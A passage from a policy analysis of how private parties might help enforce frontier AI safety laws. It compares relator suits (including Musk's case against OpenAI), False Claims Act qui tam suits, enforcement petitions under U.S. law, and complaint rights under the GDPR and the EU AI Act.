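Elon Musk made the one attempt to use a relator suit against a frontier developer. He co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015 and gave it about $38 million. In August 2024 he sued in federal court, alleging that fellow co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had committed a breach of charitable trust by turning OpenAI into a business. A charitable trust requires donated assets to be used for the purpose they were given for. In California, the attorney general is the main enforcer of charitable trusts but can grant relator status to someone else. Musk applied for that status together with Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI board member who has also worked for him.

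On 14 April 2025, the California attorney general's office denied an "application for relator status" (OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision*, 2025), so Musk could not sue on behalf of Californians. Newspapers instead described this as a decision not to join the case, as in Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2025).

MLex's *California AG refuses Musk requests to sue Altman, OpenAI* (2025) quotes the letter from Caitlin Noble, a supervising deputy attorney general. She wrote that the proposed action did not serve the public interest and that Musk appeared to want the charity's assets for himself. "As a general rule," she added, "a relator has no personal stake in the relief sought."

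Noble had grounds for suspicion, since Musk had assembled a group of investors to bid for OpenAI's assets and ran a competing AI company. *Musk Rips Calif. AG Decision To Not Join Suit Against OpenAI* (Eslinger, 2025) reports that his lawyers objected that her letter "mischaracterizes or misunderstands" the investor group. They asked the attorney general's office to reconsider and, according to *Musk may seek state judicial review of California AG's choice* (MLex, 2025), considered a challenge in the state courts. In June Noble replied that there was "no statutory basis for reconsideration" and that she was answering only as a courtesy (*Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI*, MLex, 2025).

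Musk's lawsuit continued after the refusal because he also claimed standing as a donor. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted that claim in January 2026 in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). She held that a person who creates a charitable trust may sue to enforce it, and that Musk had a "special interest" in how OpenAI used his gifts. She drew on *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964), in which the California Supreme Court let a charity's trustees sue because the attorney general could not realistically police every charity alone. The *Holt* court was much more worried about harassing lawsuits from the general public than from a few people with responsibilities to the charity.

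The attorney general therefore counted Musk's personal connection to OpenAI's assets against him, while the judge counted it in his favour. These positions are compatible because people must have something at stake to sue for themselves, but should not profit from a case they bring on the public's behalf.

Musk wanted the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure and direct $150 billion to a charitable trust (Fortune, 2026). On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors deliberated for two hours and found that he had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026). The jurors answered only the questions about time limits (The Decoder, 2026), so the trial did not settle whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. Musk announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit,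 the federal appeals court for the western states.

The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* concludes that the verdict left open whether donors to nonprofit AI labs may challenge a conversion to for-profit status. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had ruled four months earlier that Musk could, but other judges don't have to follow her.

The judge had found enough evidence for a trial, and Musk lost because he sued too late, so the outcome does not vindicate Noble. Noble turned away a serious claim because of who was bringing it. A charity with the same documents and no plan to buy OpenAI would have been much harder to refuse. The attorney general may also have had another reason to keep relators out. Bonta was then examining OpenAI's restructuring himself, and a relator seeking to block the whole transaction could have upset the negotiations that led to his agreement with the company.

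The refusal also did little to spare OpenAI, which spent another 13 months in litigation and went through a full trial. About three weeks before the trial, the company was still asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to investigate Musk for "improper and anti-competitive behavior" (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). A leave rule limits abusive suits only where plaintiffs have no other way to sue. Plaintiffs currently cannot seek the penalties in the frontier acts without the attorney general, so the rule would be much more effective there than it was against Musk.

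### Which AI cases leave would add

Leave would help most when the attorney general thinks a case deserves a ruling but has no lawyers to spare. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex is a good candidate for leave. The Midas Project's allegation raised a real question about what OpenAI's framework means, and it rested on published documents, so the group could have met the demand for direct evidence. Bonta could have granted leave without endorsing the allegation, and the group's defeat would have embarrassed his office less than losing a case of its own.

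A small watchdog would have to pay for years of litigation against one of the world's richest AI companies, and the state would keep any penalty. A competitor could afford to sue, but is the kind of applicant that the public-interest test should exclude. I expect few would apply unless the legislature also made a losing developer pay the relator's lawyers. That would bring back some of the incentive to sue for fees, though the attorney general could still reject weak claims before they cost the developer much.

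State control also helps prevent litigation abuse after a case begins. Plaintiffs have less reason to sue for a quick settlement if they can't settle freely. In England the attorney general must approve any settlement, and a frontier act could require the same. The attorney general could also vet filings for trade secrets or details that would help an attacker.

None of this helps when an attorney general has decided against enforcement, because anyone else who wants to sue still needs the attorney general's consent.

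### Can better rules fix a reluctant attorney general?

The simplest remedy is a deadline for the attorney general's decision. California's guide lists deadlines for the applicant and the defendant but none for the office. The police union apparently waited 20 months, which would be too long for a dispute about a model release. A legislature could allow 60 or 90 days, with one extension if the office was already investigating the same conduct. Provisional leave would protect an applicant whose time to sue was about to expire.

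A deadline needs a consequence, such as deemed consent, which lets the relator go ahead if the attorney general's office doesn't answer in time. This would work well against neglect, but it wouldn't stop a hostile attorney general from refusing on time. It might even produce more refusals, because an overworked office would find it safer to reject a complicated application than to let it through unread. The state would also have to keep its power to take part in the case or dismiss it later. Otherwise, a relator who got no answer would have more freedom than one who was expressly given leave.

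Written reasons would discourage careless refusals. The office already gives them in its published opinions. Because Noble's letter gave reasons, Musk's lawyers could dispute a specific finding about the investor group, and outsiders could judge whether the finding was fair. Publishing every refusal would also let people count them. But reasons put only political pressure on an attorney general, who may be happy to defend an unpopular decision.

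The remaining option is for a court to review the attorney general's refusal. In a 1985 case about Oakland's firefighters, a California appeals court suggested that judges should ask whether a refusal was "arbitrary, capricious, or unreasonable", at least where the applicant had a private right at stake. The attorney general's office rejects that standard as bad law. A legislature could adopt it for frontier AI, but the developer and the applicant might then spend a year arguing about the refusal before a court considered the alleged violation.

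A narrower version would list the permitted grounds for refusal, such as a weak claim, a relator's private stake, a conflict with a state investigation or a danger to confidential information. A judge would check only whether the attorney general had relied on one of them and had some evidence for it. The list would exclude political advantage, which even Sir Hartley Shawcross, a British attorney general who defended wide discretion, thought was the one consideration he had to ignore, whether the advantage was his own or his party's. But an attorney general with a political motive can usually find a permitted ground to cite.

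Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law, described a different remedy in the interview *Judge plants a legal time bomb under OpenAI*. She said a judge who thought an attorney general was staying out of a charity case for political reasons could appoint a "special interest party" to protect the public's interest. A frontier act could give judges a similar power, and they could choose someone with expertise and no commercial interest. But judges would first need some way to learn of the violation, and a legislature would have to decide who could ask for the appointment.

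Any of these repairs could also fail later. If a court ordered an attorney general to grant leave, the attorney general could comply and then dismiss the case, unless the legislature also limited the power to dismiss.

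## Private suits the state can take over or stop

When a private suit needs the attorney general's permission, the attorney general can block it by not answering the request. In a qui tam suit, by contrast, the private plaintiff, called the relator, needs no permission to file and can pursue the case unless the government takes it over or has it dismissed. If the case succeeds, the relator keeps part of the money.

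"Qui tam" is short for a Latin phrase that roughly means "he who prosecutes for himself as well as for the King". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013), legislatures turn to qui tam suits when they think a law needs more enforcement than officials can or want to provide. Relators, the private parties who bring these suits, have never been popular.

### How a False Claims Act case runs

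The main modern example is the federal False Claims Act, a Civil War statute that Congress strengthened in 1986. Anyone who knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes the government three times its loss, plus a penalty for each violation. Most of the money recovered comes from health care cases, such as those against clinics that bill Medicare, a federal health insurance program, for treatment their patients didn't need.

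The relator files the complaint under seal, so it stays secret, and serves it only on the government. The Justice Department then has 60 days to investigate, though judges often allow much longer. *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (David Freeman Engstrom, 2013) describes what can happen next. If the department intervenes, it takes primary responsibility for the case, and a successful relator gets 15 to 25 percent of the recovery. If it declines, the relator can continue alone for 25 to 30 percent. The department can also move to dismiss the case, or settle it over the relator's objection if a judge finds the terms fair. Congress set the higher share for declined cases to encourage relators to continue when officials refused to act for political reasons.

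A relator who wants to drop the case needs written consent from both the court and the attorney general. This guards against collusion. Suppose a defendant faces a $1 million penalty, of which the relator would get $300,000. If the defendant privately pays the relator $500,000 to drop the case, both are better off and the government gets nothing. An employee who is also suing over retaliation could hide such a payment in the employment settlement, which the employee keeps in full. Several federal appeals courts let the department veto any settlement. But the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, held in *Killingsworth* (1994) that the department needs good cause to object if it has stayed out of the case.

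### The power to stop a case

The Supreme Court settled how freely the government may end a relator's case in *United States ex rel. Polansky v. Executive Health Resources* (2023). Judge Branch's opinion in *United States ex rel. Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026) summarises the rule. The Justice Department must intervene before it can dismiss a case, but it can intervene long after first declining to if it shows good cause. The court must then give the department's view "substantial deference" and allow the dismissal in "all but the most exceptional cases". The law firm Sidley reports that one court has since ended a suit because the department offered a "reasonable argument" against it.

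The Justice Department has been using its power to dismiss private suits more often. In January 2026 Brenna Jenny, the official who oversees these cases, said the new administration had already used it 25 times, according to Morgan Lewis' *Commercial Litigation Branch Head Outlines DOJ Enforcement Priorities* (2026). The previous administration had used it about six times a year. Jenny said the most likely targets were meritless claims and allegations that were already public or under investigation. She expects department lawyers to consider dismissal every time they decline to take over a case. In 2018 the department backed the dismissal of 11 suits connected to one company that searched Medicare billing data for targets, according to the National Law Review.

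Senator Charles Grassley, who led the 1986 reform, worries that the department will stop good cases too. In a letter to the department, Grassley (2026) pointed out that an agency may oppose a suit because it is embarrassed to have missed the fraud. The department had told him of ten cases since January 2020 that it moved to dismiss after declining to join them. He has complained about one that officials stopped after nine years.

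If a frontier AI act had the same rule, a relator's suit could go ahead when the attorney general did nothing, but probably not when the attorney general wanted to protect the developer.

### What the suits bring in

Relators filed a record 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. The department opened 401 investigations itself that year. Qui tam suits, many of them filed in earlier years, produced more than $5.3 billion of the $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments. The 25 dismissals equal about 2 percent of a year's filings.

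The government has not collected all of that money. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *Fiscal Year 2025 Numbers at a Glance* (2026) notes that the total includes judgments still on appeal, among them a $1.6 billion verdict against Janssen, a Johnson & Johnson drug company.

The department's announcement credits both the government and relators with significant recoveries but does not give separate totals. Engstrom's figures for 1986 to 2011 show that cases the department joined brought in about $24 billion, or 94 percent of the money, while cases it declined brought in $1.5 billion. About 90 percent of the cases it joined produced a recovery, compared with about 10 percent of those it declined. However, a single case can now change that balance. The relators in the Janssen case went to trial without the department and won a verdict equal to about 30 percent of the qui tam total for 2025.

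### Agencies as gatekeepers

Cases the department declines may fail because it picks the stronger cases, or because they lack its support. Legislators who want to copy the model need to know which, since the department is useful as a filter only if it can recognise weak cases.

Legal scholars have wanted to give other agencies a similar role. In a 2005 article that Engstrom discusses, Matthew Stephenson argued that agencies should have more authority "to create and delimit private rights of action". Private plaintiffs bring information and money that an agency lacks, and they can act when the agency has grown too close to an industry. But they also sue whenever they can profit, even if the suit does society more harm than good, and neither they nor federal judges answer to voters. An agency that knows the whole field could allow private suits where they help and use its own staff elsewhere.

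Stephenson's agency would decide which kinds of private suit should exist, which Engstrom calls "wholesale" gatekeeping. In "retail" gatekeeping, officials review suits one at a time, as the Justice Department does. An ideal retail gatekeeper would end wasteful suits, block collusive settlements and help outmatched relators. It would also let doubtful suits proceed without joining them, which would warn judges to look closely. Engstrom gives two reasons why real gatekeepers may fall short. Private suits exist partly as a check on agencies, so giving the agency a veto "risks returning the fox to the henhouse". Officials also get more credit for large recoveries than for quietly ending bad cases.

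To see what the department does in practice, Engstrom obtained a list of more than 4,000 unsealed suits filed between 1986 and 2011 through freedom-of-information requests. He added data from court dockets, coded a random sample of 460 cases by hand and interviewed about two dozen lawyers and officials. The department had not used its dismissal power in any of the 460 cases. A search of all the dockets found 30 uses, nearly all of them over jurisdictional defects or classified information. The department hardly ever stopped a case for being weak during this period.

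It intervened in about a quarter of cases. Engstrom used a regression to find out what made intervention more likely. A regression estimates the effect of one factor while holding the others constant.

| Factor | Change in the chance of intervention |
|---|---|
| Case arose in the Ninth Circuit after *Killingsworth* | 14 points higher |
| Relator's law firm had filed at least ten earlier suits | 9 points higher |
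| Defendant was a Fortune 100 company | 7 points lower |
| Defendant was a top-50 defence contractor | 8 points lower |
| Relator had sued before | 10 points lower |
| One more active case per department fraud lawyer | 11 points lower |

*Killingsworth* made it harder for the department to veto a settlement in a case it hadn't joined, and the department apparently responded by joining more cases. Engstrom used this change to test whether the department could tell strong cases from weak ones. If it had already been choosing the strongest cases, joining more would mean taking weaker ones, and the gap in recoveries between joined and declined cases should shrink. The gap did shrink, which suggests that the department can tell the difference, although the result was much less certain when he looked only at cases that recovered money. He found no general difference between Democratic and Republican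 administrations.

The findings about large companies matter most for frontier AI, but they are hard to interpret. The department may avoid well-funded opponents, or relators may bring weaker claims against wealthy companies. Engstrom could not measure the strength of a claim directly, and about 3,000 other suits were still under seal. He concludes that judges should not treat the department's refusal to join as evidence that a case is weak.

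### The constitutional dispute

Clarissa Zafirov, a doctor, sued her employer and several related companies in 2019, alleging that they gave Medicare false diagnosis codes in order to be paid more. The Justice Department declined to join, so she litigated alone. In 2024 the defendants argued that qui tam suits violate Article II of the US Constitution, which deals with the President's powers. They made three arguments:

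- The Appointments Clause requires the President to appoint "Officers of the United States", and nobody appoints relators.
- The Vesting Clause gives executive power to the President alone, and relators use some of it.
- The Take Care Clause makes the President responsible for the faithful execution of the laws, and the President has too little control over relators to ensure it.

Kathryn Mizelle, a federal trial judge in Florida, accepted the first argument later that year and dismissed the case. She found that relators hold a continuing "office of relator" even though each handles only one case. She described them as "unaccountable, unsworn, private actors" (quoted in Morrison Foerster, 2026).

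On 1 September 2026 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, unanimously overturned her decision. Judge Branch reasoned that a relator's role ends with the case, pays at most once and cannot pass to a different relator. She compared relators to a surgeon who, the Supreme Court held in 1879, was not an officer because he examined pension applicants only when they turned up. That was enough to decide the appeal, so the court did not decide whether relators exercise significant government authority. It sent the Vesting and Take Care arguments back to the trial court.

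Those two arguments may be more dangerous for relators. Cleary Gottlieb's *Eleventh Circuit Upholds Constitutionality of FCA’s Qui Tam Provisions* (2026) notes that in *Polansky* Justice Clarence Thomas saw "substantial arguments" against qui tam under Article II, and that Justices Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett wanted the Court to consider them in a suitable case. But the Fifth Circuit held in 2001 that the Take Care Clause does not make executive lawsuits the only way to enforce federal law, though two of its judges have since asked to revisit that ruling. Morgan Lewis' *Eleventh Circuit Rejects One Constitutional Challenge But Leaves Open Questions* (2026) expects the dispute to reach the Supreme Court soon.

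Much of the defence of qui tam rests on the government's control over relators, the private parties who sue on its behalf. Li (2025), in *Revisiting the False Claims Act*, observes that the Justice Department has rarely used that control. The department's recent dismissals of relators' suits trouble Senator Grassley, but they may make the Act easier to defend because they show the department using its control.

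None of these cases would directly decide whether a state could use qui tam suits to enforce a frontier AI act in its own courts, because Article II distributes federal power. A relator who sues for California under a California statute uses California's power and is not an officer of the United States. States may also divide executive power differently from the federal government, as California, New York and Illinois do by electing the attorney general separately from the governor.

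A developer would have to rely on the state's constitution instead, perhaps by arguing that the legislature had given away powers that belong to the attorney general. The state's best reply would be that the attorney general can still take over or end the case, or veto a settlement. State judges might find federal reasoning about control persuasive, which is a good reason to write those powers clearly into the statute. A case that moved to federal court would also have to meet federal standing rules.

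### A share of a penalty

The False Claims Act mostly recovers money that the government has lost. A skipped safety test costs the state nothing, but a legislature can offer private plaintiffs a share of a penalty instead of a share of damages. *Qui Tam Actions* (1989) lists early federal statutes that divided forfeitures between the government and an informer. One, from 1794, concerned ships armed against friendly nations, though it did not expressly let the informer sue.

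Some recent False Claims Act suits look a lot like a frontier AI case. Morgan Lewis reports a substantial rise in cybersecurity suits in 2025, mainly from security staff who say that their employers ignored warnings and made false statements about compliance. An engineer who saw an AI company skip a promised test would be in a similar position. If, to win a contract, the company had falsely told a federal agency that it ran the test, the engineer might be able to sue under the False Claims Act today.

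The sums would be much smaller under a frontier act. The table applies the federal shares to the maximum penalties for a single violation.

| | $1 million penalty | $3 million penalty |
|---|---|---|
| State takes over (15 to 25 percent) | $150,000 to $250,000 | $450,000 to $750,000 |
| Relator goes on alone (25 to 30 percent) | $250,000 to $300,000 | $750,000 to $900,000 |

A lawyer working for a third of the relator's award would earn at most $100,000 from a first violation, and the case could take years. The relator could lose a career in a small, well-paid industry. Few people would sue on those terms unless courts counted each missed test or each day as a separate violation, or the developer had to pay a winning relator's legal fees, as defendants do under the False Claims Act. Fee-shifting would be the more reliable incentive because it doesn't depend on how a judge counts violations.

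Engstrom argues that giving relators a larger share when they go on alone discourages the department from leaving strong cases to capable private lawyers, because the government gives up more of the money. In Illinois, the loss would fall directly on the attorney general, whose own fund receives the penalties. A flat share would remove this problem but weaken the relator's reason to continue when the state refuses to act.

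State officials would probably be worse at judging these cases than the Justice Department is at judging fraud. Engstrom warns that the department has an unusual advantage, because its lawyers can ask the agency that paid the claim what happened. An attorney general investigating a skipped test would have no such agency to ask. The state offices that receive incident reports might have some information, but a skipped test that harmed nobody may never appear in a report.

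Legislators would also have to decide whether relators may base suits on public information. Gibson Dunn's *False Claims Act 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes that the Act generally bars suits based on allegations that are already public. A similar bar could have excluded the Midas Project's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex, which relied on documents that OpenAI had published. The bar makes sense if the aim is to reward people for new evidence, but less so if the state also wants courts to interpret vague frameworks, because outsiders can often raise questions of interpretation from the published text alone.

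Competitors would be awkward relators. *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs* (Tushnet, 2012) describes Engstrom's finding that business rivals often win qui tam suits but recover small sums. Engstrom suggested that some may be suing as part of a wider business dispute. A rival AI company might value disrupting a developer far more than a share of the penalty. A frontier act could bar competitors from acting as relators but still let them give their evidence to the attorney general.

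### What the seal would protect

A relator's complaint might explain how to get around a model's safeguards or where a company's security is weak. Filing it under seal would keep those details from attackers and let the state investigate before the developer could prepare a defence. The seal would also make it harder for the relator to use bad publicity to force a quick settlement.

The protection is temporary, since courts normally unseal a complaint once the government has decided whether to join. The frontier acts let developers redact sensitive material from what they publish, and a qui tam clause should allow the same for court papers. The Justice Department has had a few suits dismissed because they risked revealing classified information. A state could also seek dismissal where redaction wasn't enough, but a judge should check the reason, because an attorney general could use secrecy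 as an excuse to end an embarrassing case.

A long seal could be dangerous. Engstrom found that, in defence-contract cases the department decided from 2007 to 2010, investigations averaged 635 days under President George W. Bush and 744 under President Barack Obama. He also learned from interviews that some finished cases had stayed sealed because a judge or government lawyer forgot to unseal them. A fraudulent bill does little further damage during an investigation, but an unsafe model may stay in use throughout, and the developer, which could fix it, may not know about the complaint.

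A frontier act should therefore let the attorney general pass an urgent warning to the state's emergency agency immediately, and to the developer with a judge's approval. Relators should remain free to report a danger to regulators while their suit is under seal. A fixed limit on the seal, perhaps six months, would stop the state from using it to put off a difficult decision.

### When the enforcer can't keep up

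If private plaintiffs need the attorney general's leave to sue, an overworked attorney general will neglect some good cases. Qui tam suits go ahead unless the state stops them, so the same neglect lets bad cases through, and the developer has to pay for its defence. In Engstrom's sample, relators dropped about 60 percent of the cases the government declined to take over, without further litigation. They continued the other 40 percent, and few of the declined cases recovered anything.

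The Justice Department's workload is growing quickly. Gibson Dunn reports more than 780 new suits in the first half of the 2026 fiscal year. The department says over 45 percent of qui tam complaints since fiscal 2024 have come from data miners, who search public government data for signs of fraud. If a frontier act allowed suits based on public documents, someone could use AI to compare every framework with every transparency report and sue over each discrepancy. The number of suits would be limited because there are few large developers. A rule like the federal one, which bars a second suit over the same conduct while the first is pending, would limit it further. But even a few such suits could occupy the specialists an attorney general needs for a case like the one against OpenAI.

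In May 2026 the department adopted a faster procedure for suits about fraud on state-run benefit programs. Its lawyers should finish their first review within 60 days where practicable, and within 120 at most. They then investigate further, seek dismissal or let the relator proceed. Under the procedure, the cases best suited to relators are neither novel nor complex and involve less than $10 million in potential damages. Frontier AI cases would often fall below that dollar limit, but the early ones would all be novel and most would be complex. A state that copied these criteria would have to keep the cases it has the least capacity to handle.

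Engstrom suggests making the government share responsibility for a winning defendant's legal fees in cases it declined to take over. Officials would then have a reason to stop weak suits early. But for a state attorney general with a small budget, the safest response would be to dismiss every case the office didn't want to litigate itself, which would nearly restore the attorney general's monopoly on enforcement.

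An early hearing before a judge would be a better filter for frontier AI suits. The relator would have to identify the commitment the developer broke and show some evidence of the breach before the developer had to hand over any documents. An engineer with test logs or internal messages could do that, but a lawyer hoping for a quick settlement usually could not. An outsider who correctly suspected a breach but had no inside source would also fail.

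## Petitions that oblige an enforcer to decide and explain

Outsiders with no inside source would struggle under either relator design, but they can still file an enforcement petition. They tell the attorney general what looks wrong, and the law requires the office to respond. The attorney general keeps the monopoly on suing the developer.

A petition's usefulness depends on what the enforcer must do in response. Suppose a watchdog complains that a developer released a model without the safeguards in its frontier AI framework. If the attorney general only has to receive complaints, the office can file the letter and do nothing more. If the office must respond by a deadline, the watchdog gets a reply, but it may be one sentence long. If the office must also give reasons, it has to reveal whether it doubted the facts, read the framework differently or had more urgent work. The duty is strongest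 when the watchdog can ask a judge to review those reasons.

### The American default

Under U.S. federal law, people can petition an agency to enforce a statute, but they usually can't challenge a refusal in court. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners facing lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma petitioned the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), arguing that it had approved the drugs only for medical use and that untrained staff might cause painful deaths. They asked the agency to require warnings on the labels, seize the drugs from prisons and seek prosecutions.

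The head of the FDA refused. He doubted that he had jurisdiction, and said that even if he had it, he would use his discretion not to act, because he saw no serious danger to public health and no blatant fraud. An appeals court ordered the agency to do its job, but all nine justices of the Supreme Court voted to reverse.

Justice William Rehnquist, writing for eight of them, held that judges should presume they cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce. He gave several reasons:

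- An agency has to weigh whether a violation occurred, whether it would win, and whether its staff would do more good elsewhere. It knows more about these things than a court does.
- An agency that refuses to act usually isn't using force against anyone's liberty or property, which is what courts most often protect people from.
- When an agency does act, a court has a definite action to examine. A refusal gives it much less to work with.
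- A refusal resembles a prosecutor's decision not to charge someone, which has long belonged to the executive branch.

The point about staff applies strongly to a state attorney general with few AI specialists, but the point about expertise is weaker in disputes over what a published framework means, since judges routinely interpret documents.

Rehnquist left Congress free to displace the presumption by giving an agency guidelines for using its enforcement powers. His example was the statute in *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), a case about a disputed union election. Under that statute, the Secretary of Labor "shall investigate" a union member's complaint and, on finding probable cause of a violation, "shall" sue. The Secretary declined to sue, and the Supreme Court allowed the member to seek judicial review of that decision.

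The FDA's statute contained no such instruction. It authorised the agency to investigate and provided that violators "shall be imprisoned" or fined, but Rehnquist did not read those words as an order to prosecute every violator. By the same reasoning, SB 53 does not oblige California's attorney general to sue merely because it makes a developer liable to a penalty.

The Court also left open some cases, including that of an agency that "consciously and expressly" adopts a general policy so extreme that it abandons its statutory responsibilities. An attorney general who announced a policy of never enforcing a frontier AI act might fit that description, but one who quietly let each complaint lapse would be much harder to challenge.

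Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the result but not with the presumption. He would have let courts review refusals while deferring to any sensible explanation, and he thought the FDA's was good enough. He also saw a practical problem with the majority's approach, because if courts may step in when an agency refuses for an improper reason, somebody has to know the reason. He pointed out that federal law may already require agencies to explain why they deny a written petition.

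However, requiring an enforcer to explain a refusal doesn't guarantee that a court will review it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets anyone request enforcement against a nuclear plant, and its rules require it to explain any refusal in writing. A U.S. Department of Justice brief describes a case in which petitioners challenged a refusal. The appeals court dismissed the challenge because it found that neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the commission's regulations provided an adequate standard for judging the refusal.

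### What a state law would have to say

*Heckler* interprets a federal statute about federal agencies, so it does not bind a state court reviewing a state attorney general. But state judges are also reluctant to interfere with decisions not to sue, as California's cases on leave to sue show. A legislature that wanted a reviewable duty would have to write one clearly. It might look like this:

> The attorney general shall investigate a petition that identifies a duty under this act and states facts suggesting a breach. Within 120 days, the attorney general shall sue or give the petitioner written reasons for not suing. If the attorney general finds a probable breach, he or she may decline to sue only because the developer has corrected the breach, a pending case will resolve it, or the same staff are needed for named priorities. The petitioner may ask a court to review the reasons.

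The two uses of "shall" follow the union statute. The list of permitted grounds gives a judge a standard to apply, which the FDA's statute lacked. The list includes a shortage of staff, because an attorney general can't pursue every case, but an office that cites this ground must identify the work that comes first. The last sentence specifies who may sue. Californians with no personal stake can sometimes sue to make an official perform a public duty, but legislators elsewhere shouldn't assume their courts will allow the same.

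The clause should also specify what a judge may order. In *Dunlop* the Supreme Court told judges to look mainly at the Secretary's statement of reasons and to ask whether it was irrational. The Court did not decide whether judges could order the Secretary to sue. For a frontier AI act, sending a bad decision back for reconsideration would probably be enough, and it would leave the attorney general free to decide whether to sue. An order to sue would produce a lawsuit run by lawyers who didn't want to bring it, and the attorney general could fairly object that an elected constitutional officer should choose the state's cases.

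### Complaints under European data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people complain to an enforcer and take that enforcer to court. Each member state has at least one independent supervisory authority, which can investigate and fine companies. Under Article 77, people who believe that someone has unlawfully handled their personal data may complain to an authority. The authority must investigate "to the extent appropriate" and tell them the outcome within a reasonable time.

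Article 78 lets complainants challenge a legally binding decision in court, including a rejection of their complaint. They can also sue if the authority doesn't handle the complaint or doesn't inform them of its "progress or outcome" within three months. The authority doesn't have to decide within that time and can instead write to them that the investigation is continuing.

For several years it was unclear how closely judges could examine a rejection. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) settled the question in *Joined Cases C-26/22 and C-64/22* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. Courts had released two people from their remaining debts after insolvency. The public register deleted that information after six months, but SCHUFA kept it for three years. The data-protection commissioner of Hesse, a German state, rejected the two people's complaints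 and found SCHUFA's practice lawful.

When they sued, the commissioner argued that a complaint was only a kind of petition. On that view, a court could check whether he had handled the complaint, investigated appropriately and reported the outcome, but not whether his decision was right. According to noyb's *CJEU landmark rulings on “credit ranking” and review of DPAs*, authorities in several countries had assumed the same. noyb is a privacy campaign group that brings many such complaints, so it had a stake in the ruling.

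The CJEU rejected the commissioner's argument. It held that the complaints procedure is "not similar to that of a petition" and that national courts must be able to examine every relevant question of fact and law. It also held that SCHUFA could not keep the data after it was deleted from the public register, which meant the commissioner had misread the law. The narrow review he wanted would not have corrected his error.

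The court did leave authorities some discretion over the remedy, and it explained the limits of that discretion a year later. In *Judgment of the Court of Justice in Case C-768/21 Land Hessen* (Council of the European Union, 2024), a savings bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank reported this to the same Hessian commissioner but didn't tell the customer, who found out by chance and complained. The bank had disciplined the employee, who confirmed in writing that she had not copied the data or passed it on. The commissioner took no formal action, and the customer sued to have the bank fined.

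The court held that a complainant has no right to have the company fined. An authority that finds a breach must respond appropriately, and must use its powers when that is necessary and proportionate to fix the problem. In exceptional cases, it may take no further action if the company has already ended the breach and made sure it won't recur, and if leniency won't undermine strong enforcement. The CJEU's press release *Personal data protection* (2024) emphasizes measures that the company took on its own initiative.

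That division of labour would suit frontier AI. In a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, a judge could decide what the developer's framework required, while the attorney general would still choose between a penalty, a warning and no action. Other developers would get a ruling on the wording even if no penalty was imposed.

Three features of the European system would cause trouble in a frontier act. The first is delay. The commissioner decided the savings bank complaint in under six weeks, but the CJEU ruled four years later and sent the case back to a German court. A state case would not need a referral to the CJEU, but an ordinary appeal could still take longer than a model stays on the market.

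Full review also brings the company into the case. SCHUFA intervened because the ruling would decide whether its business practice was lawful. An AI developer would do the same, and a petition meant to spare it from private litigation would end in something close to a trial. Reviewing only the attorney general's reasons, as in *Dunlop*, would be cheaper for everyone, but a judge would miss some factual mistakes.

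Finally, GDPR complainants protect rights in their own data, and the CJEU relied on those rights when it required full judicial review. No individual has a comparable right to have an AI developer test its models for bioweapons risks. A state legislature would have to decide that the public's interest in an explanation justifies the cost, and choose who may represent that interest.

### The AI Act's weaker rights

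The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives complainants much less. Under Article 85, any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach may complain to a market surveillance authority, a public body that checks products on sale. The authority must take complaints into account and handle them under its own procedures. The article sets no deadline, doesn't require the authority to give reasons and creates no right to go to court. EU legislators amended the Act in July 2026, but the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no changes to Article 85 or to the other two relevant provisions, Articles 89 and 90.

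Even this modest right mostly does not cover frontier AI. Articles 53 to 55 set out the Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models, including duties to evaluate the most advanced models and report serious incidents. Only the European Commission, through its AI Office, may enforce them. The Commission tells people not to use its *AI Act complaints tool*, an online form for Article 85 complaints, for breaches of those articles. A member of the public can still write to the AI Office about a skipped evaluation, but has no formal right to complain about one.

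Article 89 of the EU AI Act gives companies that build products on someone else's model, which the Act calls downstream providers, the right to complain. Their complaint must identify the provisions at issue, describe the facts and explain why they think the developer broke the rules. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the Commission will examine what it receives and will tell complainants if they are ineligible or if the matter falls outside its remit. It does not promise them a decision by any date.

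A downstream provider knows whether a developer supplied the technical documents it was owed, but is unlikely to know whether the developer skipped an internal safety test. It may also be afraid to complain. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* reports that complainants must give their names, that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it, and that the accused developer can see the file when defending itself. Few small companies will want to take that risk with a supplier they depend on.

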